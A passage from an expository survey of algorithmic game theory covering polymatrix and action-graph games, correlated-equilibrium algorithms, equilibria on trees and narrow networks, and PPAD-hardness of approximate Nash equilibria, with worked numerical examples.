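Polymatrix games need no table over all neighbours, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This doesn't work for games in which players receive the highest of their pairwise payoffs, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left open whether those games have the polynomial expectation property. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* shows that they do. Since the neighbours randomise independently, the probability that no pairwise payoff exceeds a given value is a product with one factor per neighbour. Suppose Frank goes to the film, while Pauline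 and Robert each toss a fair coin to decide whether to go. He gets 2 if Pauline comes, which has probability ½, 1 if only Robert does, which has probability ¼, and otherwise 0. His expected payoff is 1.25.

### Food trucks on the seafront

An *action-graph game* has a network whose points are actions instead of players. A player's payoff from an action depends only on how many players choose that action and each of the actions connected to it. For example, suppose 100 food trucks each choose one of ten pitches along a seafront, and a truck's payoff depends on the number of trucks at its own pitch and at each adjacent one. Some trucks may have permits for only some of the pitches.

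Any truck can end up next to any other, so in graphical normal form every truck would have 99 neighbours and a table with up to $10^{100}$ cells. An action-graph game needs only one table per pitch. The table for each of the eight inner pitches lists the payoff for each of the 171,700 ways the other 99 trucks can divide between that pitch, the one to its left, the one to its right and everywhere else. The two end pitches have only one adjacent pitch each, so their tables need 5,050 entries each. All ten tables together contain 1,383,700 numbers.

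To compute an expected payoff, one adds the other trucks one at a time and keeps track of the probability of each combination of counts. Suppose there are only two other trucks. The first chooses our truck's pitch or an adjacent one, with probability ½ each. The second chooses our pitch with probability 0.2 and otherwise goes far away. Trucks at the same pitch share a payoff of 1 equally, and each truck at an adjacent pitch costs our truck 0.1:

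| Others at the same pitch | Others at an adjacent pitch | Probability | Our truck's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 |

The expected payoff is about 0.63. The 99 other trucks can choose between the same pitch, left, right and elsewhere in up to $4^{99}$ ways, but the table of counts never has more than 171,700 rows. Adding a truck takes at most four multiplications per row, so the whole calculation takes fewer than 70 million multiplications.

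This method runs in polynomial time if each action is connected to at most a fixed number of other actions. Finding a mixed equilibrium of such games is therefore in PPAD. It is also PPAD-hard, because these games include graphical games in which each player has few neighbours and few actions. To represent such a graphical game, we give each player separate nodes for their actions and connect them to the nodes for their neighbours' actions.

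### Correlated equilibrium

In a mixed equilibrium the players randomise independently. Aumann proposed a more general solution in 1974, in which a trusted mediator draws a profile at random and privately tells each player their own part of it. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if nobody can gain by disobeying, assuming that everyone else obeys. If $x(a)$ is the probability of profile $a$, the condition for player $i$, who is told to play $k$ and considers $l$ instead, is

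$$\sum_{a_{-i}}x(k,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(l,a_{-i})\big]\ge0,$$

where the sum runs over the other players' actions.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden illustrate this with the game of chicken. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can stop or go. Both get 4 if they stop and 0 if they both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The mediator can act as a traffic light and tell one driver, chosen by a coin toss, to go and the other to stop. Neither has a reason to disobey. There is an even better correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator sometimes tells both to stop:

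| | Both stop | Only the first goes | Only the second goes | Both go | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 5 |
| Traffic light | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 6 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | 6⅔ |

In the last row, a driver who is told to stop knows that the other driver is equally likely to stop or go. Stopping and going both have an expected payoff of 2.5, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying.

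Every mixed equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so correlated equilibria always exist. They are easier to find because their conditions are linear in the probabilities $x(a)$, whereas the conditions for a mixed equilibrium multiply different players' probabilities together. For a game in normal form, one can find a correlated equilibrium, or even one with the highest total payoff, in polynomial time by solving a *linear programme*, which optimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. But for 100 players with two actions each, the programme has $2^{100}$ variables, one for each profile.

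### Running an algorithm on a problem without a solution

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a way around this. Every linear programme has a *dual*, in which variables and conditions trade places. There are only 200 conditions here, two for each player, so the dual has 200 variables and $2^{100}$ conditions. Each variable $y_i(k,l)\ge0$ is a weight on player $i$'s switch from action $k$ to action $l$. The dual asks for weights such that, at every profile $a$, the weighted gains from switching add up to at least 1:

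$$\sum_i\sum_l y_i(a_i,l)\,\big[u_i(l,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\ge1.$$

By the theory of linear programming, a correlated equilibrium exists exactly when no such weights exist.

That no such weights exist follows from a short argument, which Papadimitriou and Roughgarden adapt from a 1989 proof by Hart and Schmeidler. For any weights, we can choose independent mixed strategies under which the weighted gains average zero. Suppose a player's weights are 3 for switching from action 0 to action 1 and 1 for switching back. Let the player choose action 0 with probability ¼ and action 1 with probability ¾. If switching from 0 to 1 gains $g$ against the others' actions, switching back gains $-g$, and the weighted average is

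$$3\cdot\tfrac14\cdot g-1\cdot\tfrac34\cdot g=0.$$

With more actions, the steady state of a Markov chain gives suitable probabilities. If the total averages zero, it can't be 1 or more at every profile.

The algorithm then runs the *ellipsoid method* on the dual anyway. This method keeps an ellipsoid that would contain a solution if there were one. At each step it takes the centre as a candidate, finds a condition that the candidate violates, and uses that condition to cut away part of the ellipsoid. Here the candidate is a set of weights, for which the algorithm computes the mixed strategies with zero average gain. It then averages all $2^{100}$ conditions under those strategies into a single condition. The candidate violates this condition, so the algorithm can use it for the cut.

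After polynomially many steps, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, so the polynomially many conditions used so far must already contradict each other. The dual of this smaller system has one variable for each combination of mixed strategies that came up along the way. Its solution gives the probabilities with which a mediator should choose among these combinations to produce a correlated equilibrium. The mediator picks one combination and then draws each player's action independently from that player's mixed strategy.

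To construct the smaller system, the algorithm must compute each player's expected gain from each switch under each combination of mixed strategies, which is a difference between two expected payoffs. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time for any succinct game of polynomial type with the polynomial expectation property. These games include graphical games in graphical normal form, for which finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

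A coarse approximation of a correlated equilibrium can be found without computing expected payoffs exactly. The players play the game repeatedly, and each switches to another action with a probability proportional to how much they regret not having played it before. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. However, the number of rounds needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows with a power of $1/\varepsilon$, while the ellipsoid approach takes time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

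### A rounding problem and its solution

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden rounded the probabilities from the Markov chains to keep the numbers short, and wrongly claimed that the result would still be an exact correlated equilibrium. *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2010) shows that it can fail to be one even in small games. The paper also proves that no natural algorithm that gets its conditions in the same way and uses numbers of finite length can always find an exact correlated equilibrium, however long it runs. An $\varepsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium can still be computed in time polynomial in the length of the game's description and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

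A year later, Jiang and Leyton-Brown found an exact version in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. Since the weighted gains average zero under the chosen mixed strategies, they must total zero or less for at least one pure profile. That profile's condition is violated, so the algorithm can use it instead of the average. To find the profile, the algorithm fixes the players' actions one at a time, using expected payoffs at each step to keep the average over the remaining players at or below zero.

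The conditions now contain only payoffs from the game itself, so no rounding is needed. The output is also simpler. It is a list of polynomially many pure profiles with a probability for each. For 100 players with two actions each, 201 profiles are enough.

### Finding the best correlated equilibrium

In standard normal form, finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is as easy as finding any correlated equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the highest-payoff one is NP-hard for graphical games, even if players have few neighbours and the network is bipartite, meaning that the players divide into two groups and every line joins players from different groups.

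We can see why from the earlier game, where each clause player has only one action and gets 1 if its clause is true. No player can affect their own payoff, so every distribution over profiles is a correlated equilibrium. The best one uses only settings that satisfy as many clauses as possible, so finding it would tell us whether the formula is satisfiable.

The ellipsoid approach fails here because the extra objective changes the dual. The algorithm would have to determine whether any profile has a total payoff above a given number, and expected payoffs under mixed strategies aren't enough to determine this. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed how to find the best correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for some classes of games, such as anonymous games.

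### When recommendations carry no good or bad news

*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, October 2026) studies *constant-expectation correlated equilibria*, in which a player who obeys has the same expected payoff whatever the recommendation. The traffic light lacks this property, because a driver gets 5 when told to go and 1 when told to stop. Every mixed equilibrium has it, because all the actions a player uses have the same expected payoff. Some other correlated equilibria have it too. For example, if two friends only want to be together, and a mediator tosses a coin to send both to the film or both to the opera, each gets 1 either way.

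These equilibria matter in games with several stages, when players see all their recommendations in advance. A player who knows that a later stage will go badly may want to act differently now to avoid it.

For a fixed number of players, one can find an approximate solution by trying many possible values for each player's constant payoff and solving a linear programme for each combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-hard for polymatrix games, even if every player has two actions and at most three neighbours. (They used versions of GPT to help prove some of their hardness results.)

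Their proof changes the payoffs of a polymatrix game. Let $d$ be the amount by which action 1 beats action 0 for some player, given what the neighbours do. In the new game, the player gets

$$\tfrac12+\alpha d\ \text{ for action 0},\qquad \tfrac12+\tfrac12 d\ \text{ for action 1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between ¼ and ½. Action 1 is still better exactly when $d$ is positive, so the best replies are the same as before.

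Suppose the mediator recommends both actions with positive probability. The player obeys a recommendation of action 1 only if the expected value of $d$ given that recommendation is at least zero, and obeys a recommendation of action 0 only if the corresponding value is at most zero. But the expected payoff must be the same in both cases, so ½ times the first value equals $\alpha$ times the second. Both values must therefore be zero, and the player is indifferent whatever the mediator recommends. If the mediator always recommends the same action, that action is a best reply on average.

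In a polymatrix game, $d$ is a sum with one term per neighbour, so its average depends only on how often each neighbour plays each action and not on how their choices are correlated. If the players keep these probabilities but randomise independently, they are in a mixed equilibrium of the original game. An algorithm for finding a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium can therefore be used to find a mixed equilibrium, provided that each player's probabilities are easy to compute from its output.

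The argument still works with small constant errors. For example, the problem remains PPAD-hard if a player's expected payoff can differ from a constant by 0.01 on average and players can gain up to 0.006 by disobeying.

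## Which networks make mixed equilibria easier to find?

With local tables, pure equilibria are easy to find on a tree, because an algorithm can pass lists of compatible actions from one player to the next. Kearns and colleagues used the same idea for mixed equilibria in 2001, but there the lists have to contain probabilities instead of actions, and there are infinitely many probabilities. The method works well for approximate equilibria but less well for exact ones.

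### Three players in a line

Suppose that V sits between U and W, and that each of the three chooses 0 or 1. They get the following payoffs, and 0 in all other cases:

| Player | Payoff for playing 0 | Payoff for playing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 if V plays 0 | 1 if V plays 1 |
| V | 3 | 5 if W plays 1, plus 1 if U plays 1 |
| W | 1 if V plays 1 | 0.7 |

Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the probabilities that U, V and W play 1. The algorithm picks one player as the root of the tree, here W, and starts from the leaves, here U. Since U wants to match V, U's best response is $u=0$ if $v<½$, $u=1$ if $v>½$, and any $u$ if $v=½$. The algorithm records these pairs $(u,v)$ and moves on to V.

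V gets 3 from playing 0 and expects $5w+u$ from playing 1. For each pair of $v$ and $w$, the algorithm looks for a $u$ that leaves both U and V content:

| $v$ | $u$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| between 0 and ½ | 0 | 0.6 |
| ½ | 0 to 1 | $(3-u)/5$, so 0.4 to 0.6 |
| between ½ and 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 to 1 |

W expects $v$ from playing 0 and gets 0.7 from playing 1. W therefore has no reason to switch if $v<0.7$ and $w=1$, if $v>0.7$ and $w=0$, or if $v=0.7$, whatever $w$ is. Of these combinations, only $v=0.7$ and $w=0.4$ fits the table. The algorithm then goes back towards the leaves and finds that U has to play 1, because $v$ is more than ½. The game's only equilibrium is therefore $u=1$, $v=0.7$, $w=0.4$.

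Pairs are enough for the tables because U's side of the tree depends on W's side only through V. If several branches meet at a player, the algorithm searches for a combination of strategies, one from each branch, that gives the player no incentive to change strategy. The tables represent every equilibrium of the game, and Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists, so at least one entry remains at the root.

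### A grid of probabilities

A computer can't store an entry for every pair of real numbers, so the polynomial-time version of the algorithm restricts players to probabilities that are multiples of some spacing $\tau$. Each table then has about $1/\tau^2$ entries. The algorithm also accepts any strategy whose payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply's.

In the example, if $\tau=¼$, the grid point closest to the equilibrium is $u=1$, $v=0.75$, $w=0.5$. With V's payoffs divided by 6 so that they lie between 0 and 1, V could gain about 0.02 by deviating, W could gain 0.025, and U could gain nothing. This grid point is therefore an approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon=0.025$.

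Kearns and colleagues prove that there is always a suitable grid point if

$$\tau\le\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2^{k+2}\,k\log k},\ \frac{2}{k\log^2(k/2)}\right),$$

where $k$ is the largest number of players in any local table, including the player whose table it is, and the logarithms are to base 2. The number of players in the whole game doesn't appear, so a tree with a million players needs no finer a grid than one with a hundred. With three neighbours per player and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the spacing is 1/5,120, and each table has about 26 million entries.

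At each player, the algorithm tries all combinations of the player's and the neighbours' strategies, about $(1/\tau)^k$ in total. Because $k$ is in the exponent, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game only if $k$ has a fixed limit, although Kearns and colleagues describe it as polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $2^k$, and therefore in the size of the game. With seven neighbours and $\varepsilon=0.1$, there are about $10^{43}$ combinations, while the player's local table has only 256 entries. Feige, Krauthgamer and Naor therefore asked, in a list of open problems for their course *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2008), whether the algorithm could be extended to trees in which players have any number of neighbours.

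The grid can be much coarser. An expected payoff is linear in each player's probability, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, changing one probability by $\tau$ changes the payoff by at most $\tau$. Changing all $k$ of them changes it by at most $k\tau$, so a spacing of $\varepsilon/(2k)$ is enough. With three neighbours ($k=4$) and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that spacing is 1/80. The running time then grows like $(k/\varepsilon)^k$, which matches a result Ortiz published in 2014. This is much smaller than $(2^k/\varepsilon)^k$, but $k$ is still in the exponent.

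Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, avoided considering every combination of the neighbours' strategies by rounding expected payoffs as well as probabilities. The benefit is easiest to see in a polymatrix game, where payoffs from different neighbours add up. If a player has 50 neighbours, the algorithm can add their payoffs one neighbour at a time, keeping only a rounded running total for each of the player's actions. Rounding errors also add up, so the payoff grid has to get finer, but only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

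For any fixed number of actions, their algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. If the number of actions grows with the logarithm of the number of players, it takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. Some limit on the number of actions is necessary because every two-player game is a game on a tree, and Chen, Deng and Teng showed that two-player games with many actions have no approximation algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$ unless every problem in PPAD is solvable in polynomial time.

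### Networks that are nearly trees

On the grid, each player has finitely many strategies, and whether a player is content with its strategy depends only on its own choice and those of its neighbours. Finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is then the same kind of constraint problem as finding a pure one, except that a solution always exists. The dynamic programming used to find pure equilibria on networks of bounded treewidth therefore works here too, as long as the numbers of neighbours and actions per player are also bounded.

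Kearns and colleagues suggest merging players until the network is a tree. For example, if six players sit in a ring, merging players 2 and 6, and players 3 and 5, leaves the line 1, {2, 6}, {3, 5}, 4. The algorithm stores a strategy for each member of a merged group and checks that the members are content with each other's strategies. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest merged group.

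Ortiz and Irfan's algorithm also covers networks with bounded hypertree width, and it doesn't need a limit on the number of neighbours.

### Exact equilibria

These algorithms can't provide many digits of precision, because their running time grows with a power of $1/\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of $10^{-20}$, even a single table would be far too large.

Kearns and colleagues also give an exact version that stores each table as a collection of rectangles. In the three-player example, the table for V and W consists of five line segments, which count as rectangles of zero width. If we plot $w$ from left to right and $v$ from bottom to top, the segments form a connected line. It runs along the bottom to $w=0.6$, goes up to $v=½$, turns back to $w=0.4$, goes up to the top and continues to the right-hand edge.

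With two actions per player, the tables always have this form. A player who mixes must be indifferent between the two actions, so any mixture is equally good for that player. The corners of the rectangles are rational, and unlike Nash's poker game, every such game on a tree has at least one equilibrium with rational probabilities, which a computer can write down exactly.

The problem is the number of rectangles. A leaf's table has at most three, but each way of choosing one rectangle from every incoming table can create two new ones. Kearns and colleagues could show only that the number never exceeds $3^n$.

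In *An Efficient, Exact Algorithm for Solving Tree-Structured Graphical Games*, Littman, Kearns and Singh tried to avoid this growth by discarding most of the equilibria. For each $w$, their algorithm stores a single value of $v$, except at no more than $2n$ breakpoints, where V may play anything between two values. It takes time proportional to $n^2\log n+n^2 2^k$. However, Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg showed in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited* (2006) that the algorithm's output is not always an equilibrium.

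The algorithm fails even on the three-player game. Going from left to right, it keeps $v=0$ as long as it can, until $w=0.6$, and then jumps to $v=1$. It assumes that V can play any $v$ from 0 to 1 when $w=0.6$. W is indifferent only at $v=0.7$, so the algorithm chooses $v=0.7$ and $w=0.6$, and assigns U the strategy 1. But V then expects 4 from playing 1 and 3 from playing 0, so V would rather always play 1. The real equilibrium has $w=0.4$ and lies on the part of the line that the jump cut out.

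No such shortcut is necessary on a path, because the complete tables stay small. Elkind and colleagues proved that each further player adds at most two new end points to the intervals that define the rectangles. For two-action games, their algorithm computes all equilibria in quadratic time on a path. It takes polynomial time on any network in which no player has more than two neighbours, since these networks consist of separate paths and cycles.

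If the tree has branches, the rectangles from different branches can combine in many ways, and the same algorithm can take exponential time. Elkind and colleagues show that this is true of any two-pass algorithm of this type, even on trees with pathwidth 2 and a fixed limit on the number of neighbours. A different kind of algorithm might still run in polynomial time. In 2008, Feige and colleagues listed this as an open question for two-action trees.

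### Equilibria with good payoffs

Since the tables represent all equilibria, one can also use them to look for a good equilibrium. By storing some extra information, the grid algorithm of Kearns and colleagues can approximately maximise a chosen player's payoff, the total payoff, or the worst-off player's payoff.

However, it finds approximate equilibria, which can be much better than any exact one. Suppose two players each get 0.99 if they cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. If both defect, each gets 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.01, mutual cooperation is an approximate equilibrium with a total payoff of 1.98. In the only exact equilibrium, both players defect and the total is 0.02. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg raise this concern in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* and look for exact equilibria instead.

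They find that the best one can be impossible to write down as fractions, even on a path of three players with integer payoffs. In their example, U always gets 0. W gets 1 for choosing a different action from V, and V gets:

| | W plays 0 | W plays 1, U plays 0 | W plays 1, U plays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V plays 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| V plays 1 | −1 if U plays 0, −2 if U plays 1 | 4 | 3 |

V wants to match W, and W wants to differ from V, so this is a kind of matching pennies in which the stakes depend on U. In equilibrium, U can use any probability $u$, V plays each action half the time, and W plays 1 with probability $(u+1)/(u+2)$. The total payoff is

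$$\frac12+\frac{(3-u)(u+1)}{u+2}.$$

The total is highest at $u=\sqrt5-2\approx0.236$, where it is about 2.03. With $u=0$, all the probabilities are rational, and the total is 2. On longer paths, the best equilibrium can require roots of polynomials of any degree.

Elkind and colleagues therefore settle for an exact equilibrium whose total payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For paths, they state a running time proportional to $n^4P^3/\varepsilon^3$, where $P$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. They state similar results for trees whose tables stay small, and for equilibria that give each player a required minimum payoff to within $\varepsilon$.

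But their proof seems to have a gap. They round each player's probability down to a nearby grid point or corner, and argue that the result is still an equilibrium because every pair of neighbours stays inside the same rectangle. Checking pairs is not enough, because whether V is playing a best response depends on U and W together. In the three-player example, $w$ has to equal $(u+1)/(u+2)$ exactly, and rounding $u$ and $w$ separately usually breaks this equality. The rounded profile is still an approximate equilibrium, and the theorem may still be true.

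### Hardness on narrow networks

Elkind and colleagues also proved in their 2006 paper that finding a mixed equilibrium of a two-action game is PPAD-complete, even when each player has at most three neighbours and the network's pathwidth is bounded by a constant. Lampis and Lu cite this paper for PPAD-hardness at pathwidth 2. However, the abstract of the 2006 paper gives pathwidth 2 for a different result, that two-pass algorithms take exponential time, and doesn't state the constant in the PPAD result.

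Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020) proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-hard even if the network is a tree, which has no cycles, and players have at most 20 actions. This result appeared in *Tree polymatrix games are PPAD-hard*, the first version of *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard*.

Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani start from the problem of finding a fixed point of a function that maps a square to itself. An arithmetic circuit computes the function step by step. In earlier constructions, the circuit had to keep many bits at the same time. They instead store all the bits in the digits of a single number, so that 1, 0 and 1 become binary 0.101, or 0.625. Their circuit never has to keep more than eight numbers at once.

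The game has a line of players, one for each step of the circuit. Each player has a pair of actions for every number in its step, and the probability of the first action in the pair represents the number, scaled to lie between 0 and 0.1. Another player between each two consecutive players ensures that each step's numbers follow correctly from those of the step before, using gadgets like those in the original PPAD-completeness proof.

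This only works if every pair of actions has the same total probability. The construction forces this by giving each player on the line an extra neighbour, who plays hide-and-seek with them for high stakes and wins by guessing the pair that contains the player's action. The player's best defence is to use all pairs equally often.

At a fixed point, the circuit's output equals its input, but the two are at opposite ends of the line, and connecting the ends would create a cycle. Each step therefore has two more numbers, which carry the output back to the start. That makes ten numbers per step, so there are ten pairs and 20 actions.

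The resulting network is a line with one extra player attached to each player on it, so it has pathwidth 1. In a revision from October 2026, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani removed the extra players by merging each player on the line with the extra player attached to the next one. This leaves a simple path whose players have at most $20^2=400$ actions.

Finding a mixed equilibrium is also PPAD-hard when the game is given by local tables (graphical normal form) instead of in polymatrix form, even at pathwidth 1, if players can have 20 actions. Each player in the tree has at most three neighbours, so a local table needs at most $20^4=160{,}000$ entries, and the conversion takes polynomial time. The statement about pathwidth 2 is therefore correct for games with that many actions, whatever its original source.

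Finding a mixed equilibrium in a game on a path is easy when each player has two actions and hard when each has 400. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani list the cases in between as open, along with polymatrix games on trees where each player has two actions.

### Why bounded width is enough for pure equilibria

For pure equilibria, bounded treewidth settles the matter if payoffs are in local tables. For mixed equilibria, it also depends on whether the equilibrium has to be exact. In the following table, "polynomial" for approximate equilibria means polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$:

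| Network | Actions | Pure | Approximate mixed | Exact mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths and cycles | 2 | in P | polynomial | polynomial |
| Trees with a fixed limit on neighbours | 2 | in P | polynomial | open |
| Pathwidth up to some constant, at most three neighbours | 2 | in P | polynomial | PPAD-complete |
| Trees with at most three neighbours | 20 | in P | polynomial | PPAD-complete |
| Paths | 400 | in P | polynomial | PPAD-complete |

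The difference comes from how much information can pass through one player. On a tree where each player has 20 actions, a pure strategy conveys only which of the 20 was chosen, so a list of action pairs for two neighbours has at most 400 entries, however large the game. A probability can have any number of digits, and the proof for trees uses these digits as the memory of an entire computation. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, only about the first $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ digits matter, which again limits how much information can pass from one side of the tree to the other.

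## How good an approximation can be found?

The first hardness proofs for mixed equilibria apply only when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the game grows, exponentially in one proof and polynomially in the other. Neither proof rules out an algorithm that takes $n^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps, which is polynomial time for every fixed $\varepsilon$. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile is an approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon=1$. Theorists have since determined, in some cases exactly, how large $\varepsilon$ must be before the problem stops being hard.

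### Hardness at a constant tolerance

In *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2018), Rubinstein proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard at some constant tolerance, even for polymatrix games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player. The proof adapts a construction on an $n$-dimensional cube. Halving the cube in each direction creates $2^n$ cells, and each coordinate only has to indicate one of two halves, which it can do despite a constant error. In the three-dimensional cube that Daskalakis and colleagues used, a coordinate needs many accurate digits.

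The proof uses *generalised circuits*, which Chen, Deng and Teng introduced for their work on two-player games. The variables of a generalised circuit take values between 0 and 1, and each is the output of exactly one gate. Like the gadgets in the original proof, the gates can produce constants, copy, scale, add, subtract and compare values, and compute NOT, AND and OR. They may form loops, and the task is to find values that satisfy every gate to within $\varepsilon$. For example, a loop can require that $x=1-x$. Without errors, $x$ must be ½. If the gate for the constant 1 and the subtraction gate can each be off by 0.1, $x$ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.55.

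Rubinstein's constant was very small and unspecified, so anyone who reduced generalised circuits to another problem proved hardness only for some unspecified constant, which might have been one in a million.

### Pure-Circuit

Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos found a way to get explicit constants by removing the numbers. In their problem *Pure-Circuit*, a node can be 0, 1 or ⊥, which stands for anything that isn't a clean bit. There are three kinds of gate:

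| Gate | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0 or 1 | the opposite bit |
| NOT | ⊥ | anything |
| OR | at least one 1 | 1 |
| OR | two 0s | 0 |
| OR | any other combination | anything |
| PURIFY | 0 or 1 | two copies of the bit |
| PURIFY | ⊥ | two values, of which at least one is 0 or 1 |

Every node is the output of exactly one gate, and loops are allowed. Finding values that satisfy all the gates is PPAD-complete.

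Without PURIFY the problem would be trivial, since one could set every node to ⊥. Suppose a PURIFY gate turns $u$ into $v$ and $w$, an OR gate combines these into $z$, and a NOT gate turns $z$ back into $u$. If $u$ were a bit, $v$, $w$ and $z$ would all equal it, and the NOT gate would then require $u$ to be the opposite bit. So $u$ must be ⊥, and then at least one of $v$ and $w$ is a bit. That bit can't be 1, because $z$ would be 1 and $u$ would be 0. Nor can $v$ and $w$ both be 0, because $z$ would be 0 and $u$ would be 1. The only solutions make one of $v$ and $w$ equal to 0 and the other three nodes ⊥.

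PURIFY replaces the tiny grid of 68,921 points that the original proof used to make sure most of the extracted bits were reliable. Each PURIFY gate splits a node in two, so three layers of gates give eight copies. At most one of the copies is ⊥, because a gate can pass ⊥ to only one of its two outputs.

Pure-Circuit led to the following thresholds for games with two actions per player:

| Payoffs given as | Type of equilibrium | PPAD-hard for | Polynomial time for |
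|---|---|---|---|
| local tables | approximate | $\varepsilon<1/2$ | $\varepsilon\ge1/2$ |
| local tables | well-supported | $\varepsilon<1$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
| polymatrix | approximate | $\varepsilon<1/12$ | $\varepsilon\ge0.191$ |
| polymatrix | well-supported | $\varepsilon<1/3$ | $\varepsilon\ge1/3$ |

### Turning a gate into players

The first two rows come from *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games*. To see why well-supported equilibria are hard at a tolerance as high as 0.9, let each node of Pure-Circuit be a player who chooses between 0 and 1. A player who always plays 0 represents 0, one who always plays 1 represents 1, and one who mixes represents ⊥. Each PURIFY gate also gets five extra players, the copiers. The payoffs are 1 for the following actions and 0 otherwise:

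| Player | Gets 1 for playing |
|---|---|
| output of NOT | the opposite of the input's action |
| output of OR | 1 if at least one input plays 1; 0 if both play 0 |
| copier | the same as the input of PURIFY |
| first output of PURIFY | 1 if all five copiers play 1; 0 if not |
| second output of PURIFY | 1 if at least one copier plays 1; 0 if none does |

If the inputs determine what a NOT or OR gate should output, the output player gets a payoff of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. This difference is more than 0.9, so the output player never plays the wrong action in a well-supported equilibrium. By the same argument, PURIFY copies a clean bit correctly.

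If the input of PURIFY mixes, the copiers may do anything, but at least one output still always plays 0 or always plays 1. Suppose the copiers play 1 with an average probability of at most ½. They randomise independently, so the probability that all five play 1 is at most $1/2^5=1/32$. The first output therefore gets an expected payoff of at least 31/32 for playing 0 and at most 1/32 for playing 1. The difference is at least 0.9375, so it must always play 0. If the average is at least ½, the probability that no copier plays 1 is at most 1/32, so the second output must always play 1.

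Eight copiers are enough for a tolerance of 0.99, and for each tolerance below 1, some fixed number is enough. At a tolerance of 1, every profile is well supported, so any profile is a solution.

In an ordinary approximate equilibrium, players are less reliable. At a tolerance of 0.4, a player can choose an action that is worse by 1 up to 40% of the time. But one can replace each player with a large group and let the next gate's players respond to the group's majority. If every member is right about 60% of the time, the majority is almost always right. For PURIFY, the first output group can aim to play 1 only if more than 55% of the input group do, and the second only if more than 45% do. If the members of the input group play 1 with an average probability of at most ½, the share who play 1 will rarely exceed 55%, so the first output group has a clear reason to play 0. If the average is at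 least ½, the share will rarely fall below 45%, so the second has a clear reason to play 1.

The groups have to get larger as the tolerance approaches ½, but their size doesn't depend on the number of gates. At ½ the method fails, because players can toss coins regardless of their input, and then their majority carries no information about it.

### Tossing coins

At a tolerance of ½, an algorithm can simply have every player choose between their two actions by tossing a fair coin. Each player's expected payoff is then halfway between the expected payoffs of the two actions. These differ by at most 1, so no player can gain more than ½ by deviating.

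The bound is often loose. If all five players in FRIENDS toss coins, and we halve the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1, Frank and George can gain nothing and the other three can each gain 0.125.

This algorithm doesn't use the payoffs, so it works equally well whether they are given by big tables, local tables, programs or black boxes. Finding an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance below ½ is PPAD-hard even with local tables. For two-action games with local tables, a coin toss therefore gives the best tolerance that any algorithm can guarantee in polynomial time, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved that fast.

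With $m$ actions per player, uniform mixing guarantees only a $(1-1/m)$-approximate equilibrium. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve ½ for games given by local payoff tables, whatever the number of actions. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conjecture is false if the End-of-the-Line problem takes nearly exponential time. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any constant below 1 for all games with a bounded number of neighbours per player.

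The proof starts with a game $G$ that has a few players and is hard at some small tolerance, and builds a game $H$ with more players. Each player of $H$ submits a list of profiles of $G$, one for each of $t$ rounds. In every round, the payoff rule scores the submitted profiles by how well their actions do against the current mix of submissions, and reduces the weight of low-scoring lists until a fixed fraction of the total weight is left. A player gets 1 if their list never loses weight, and 0 otherwise. If half the weight survives each round, the average payoff after seven rounds is below 0.01.

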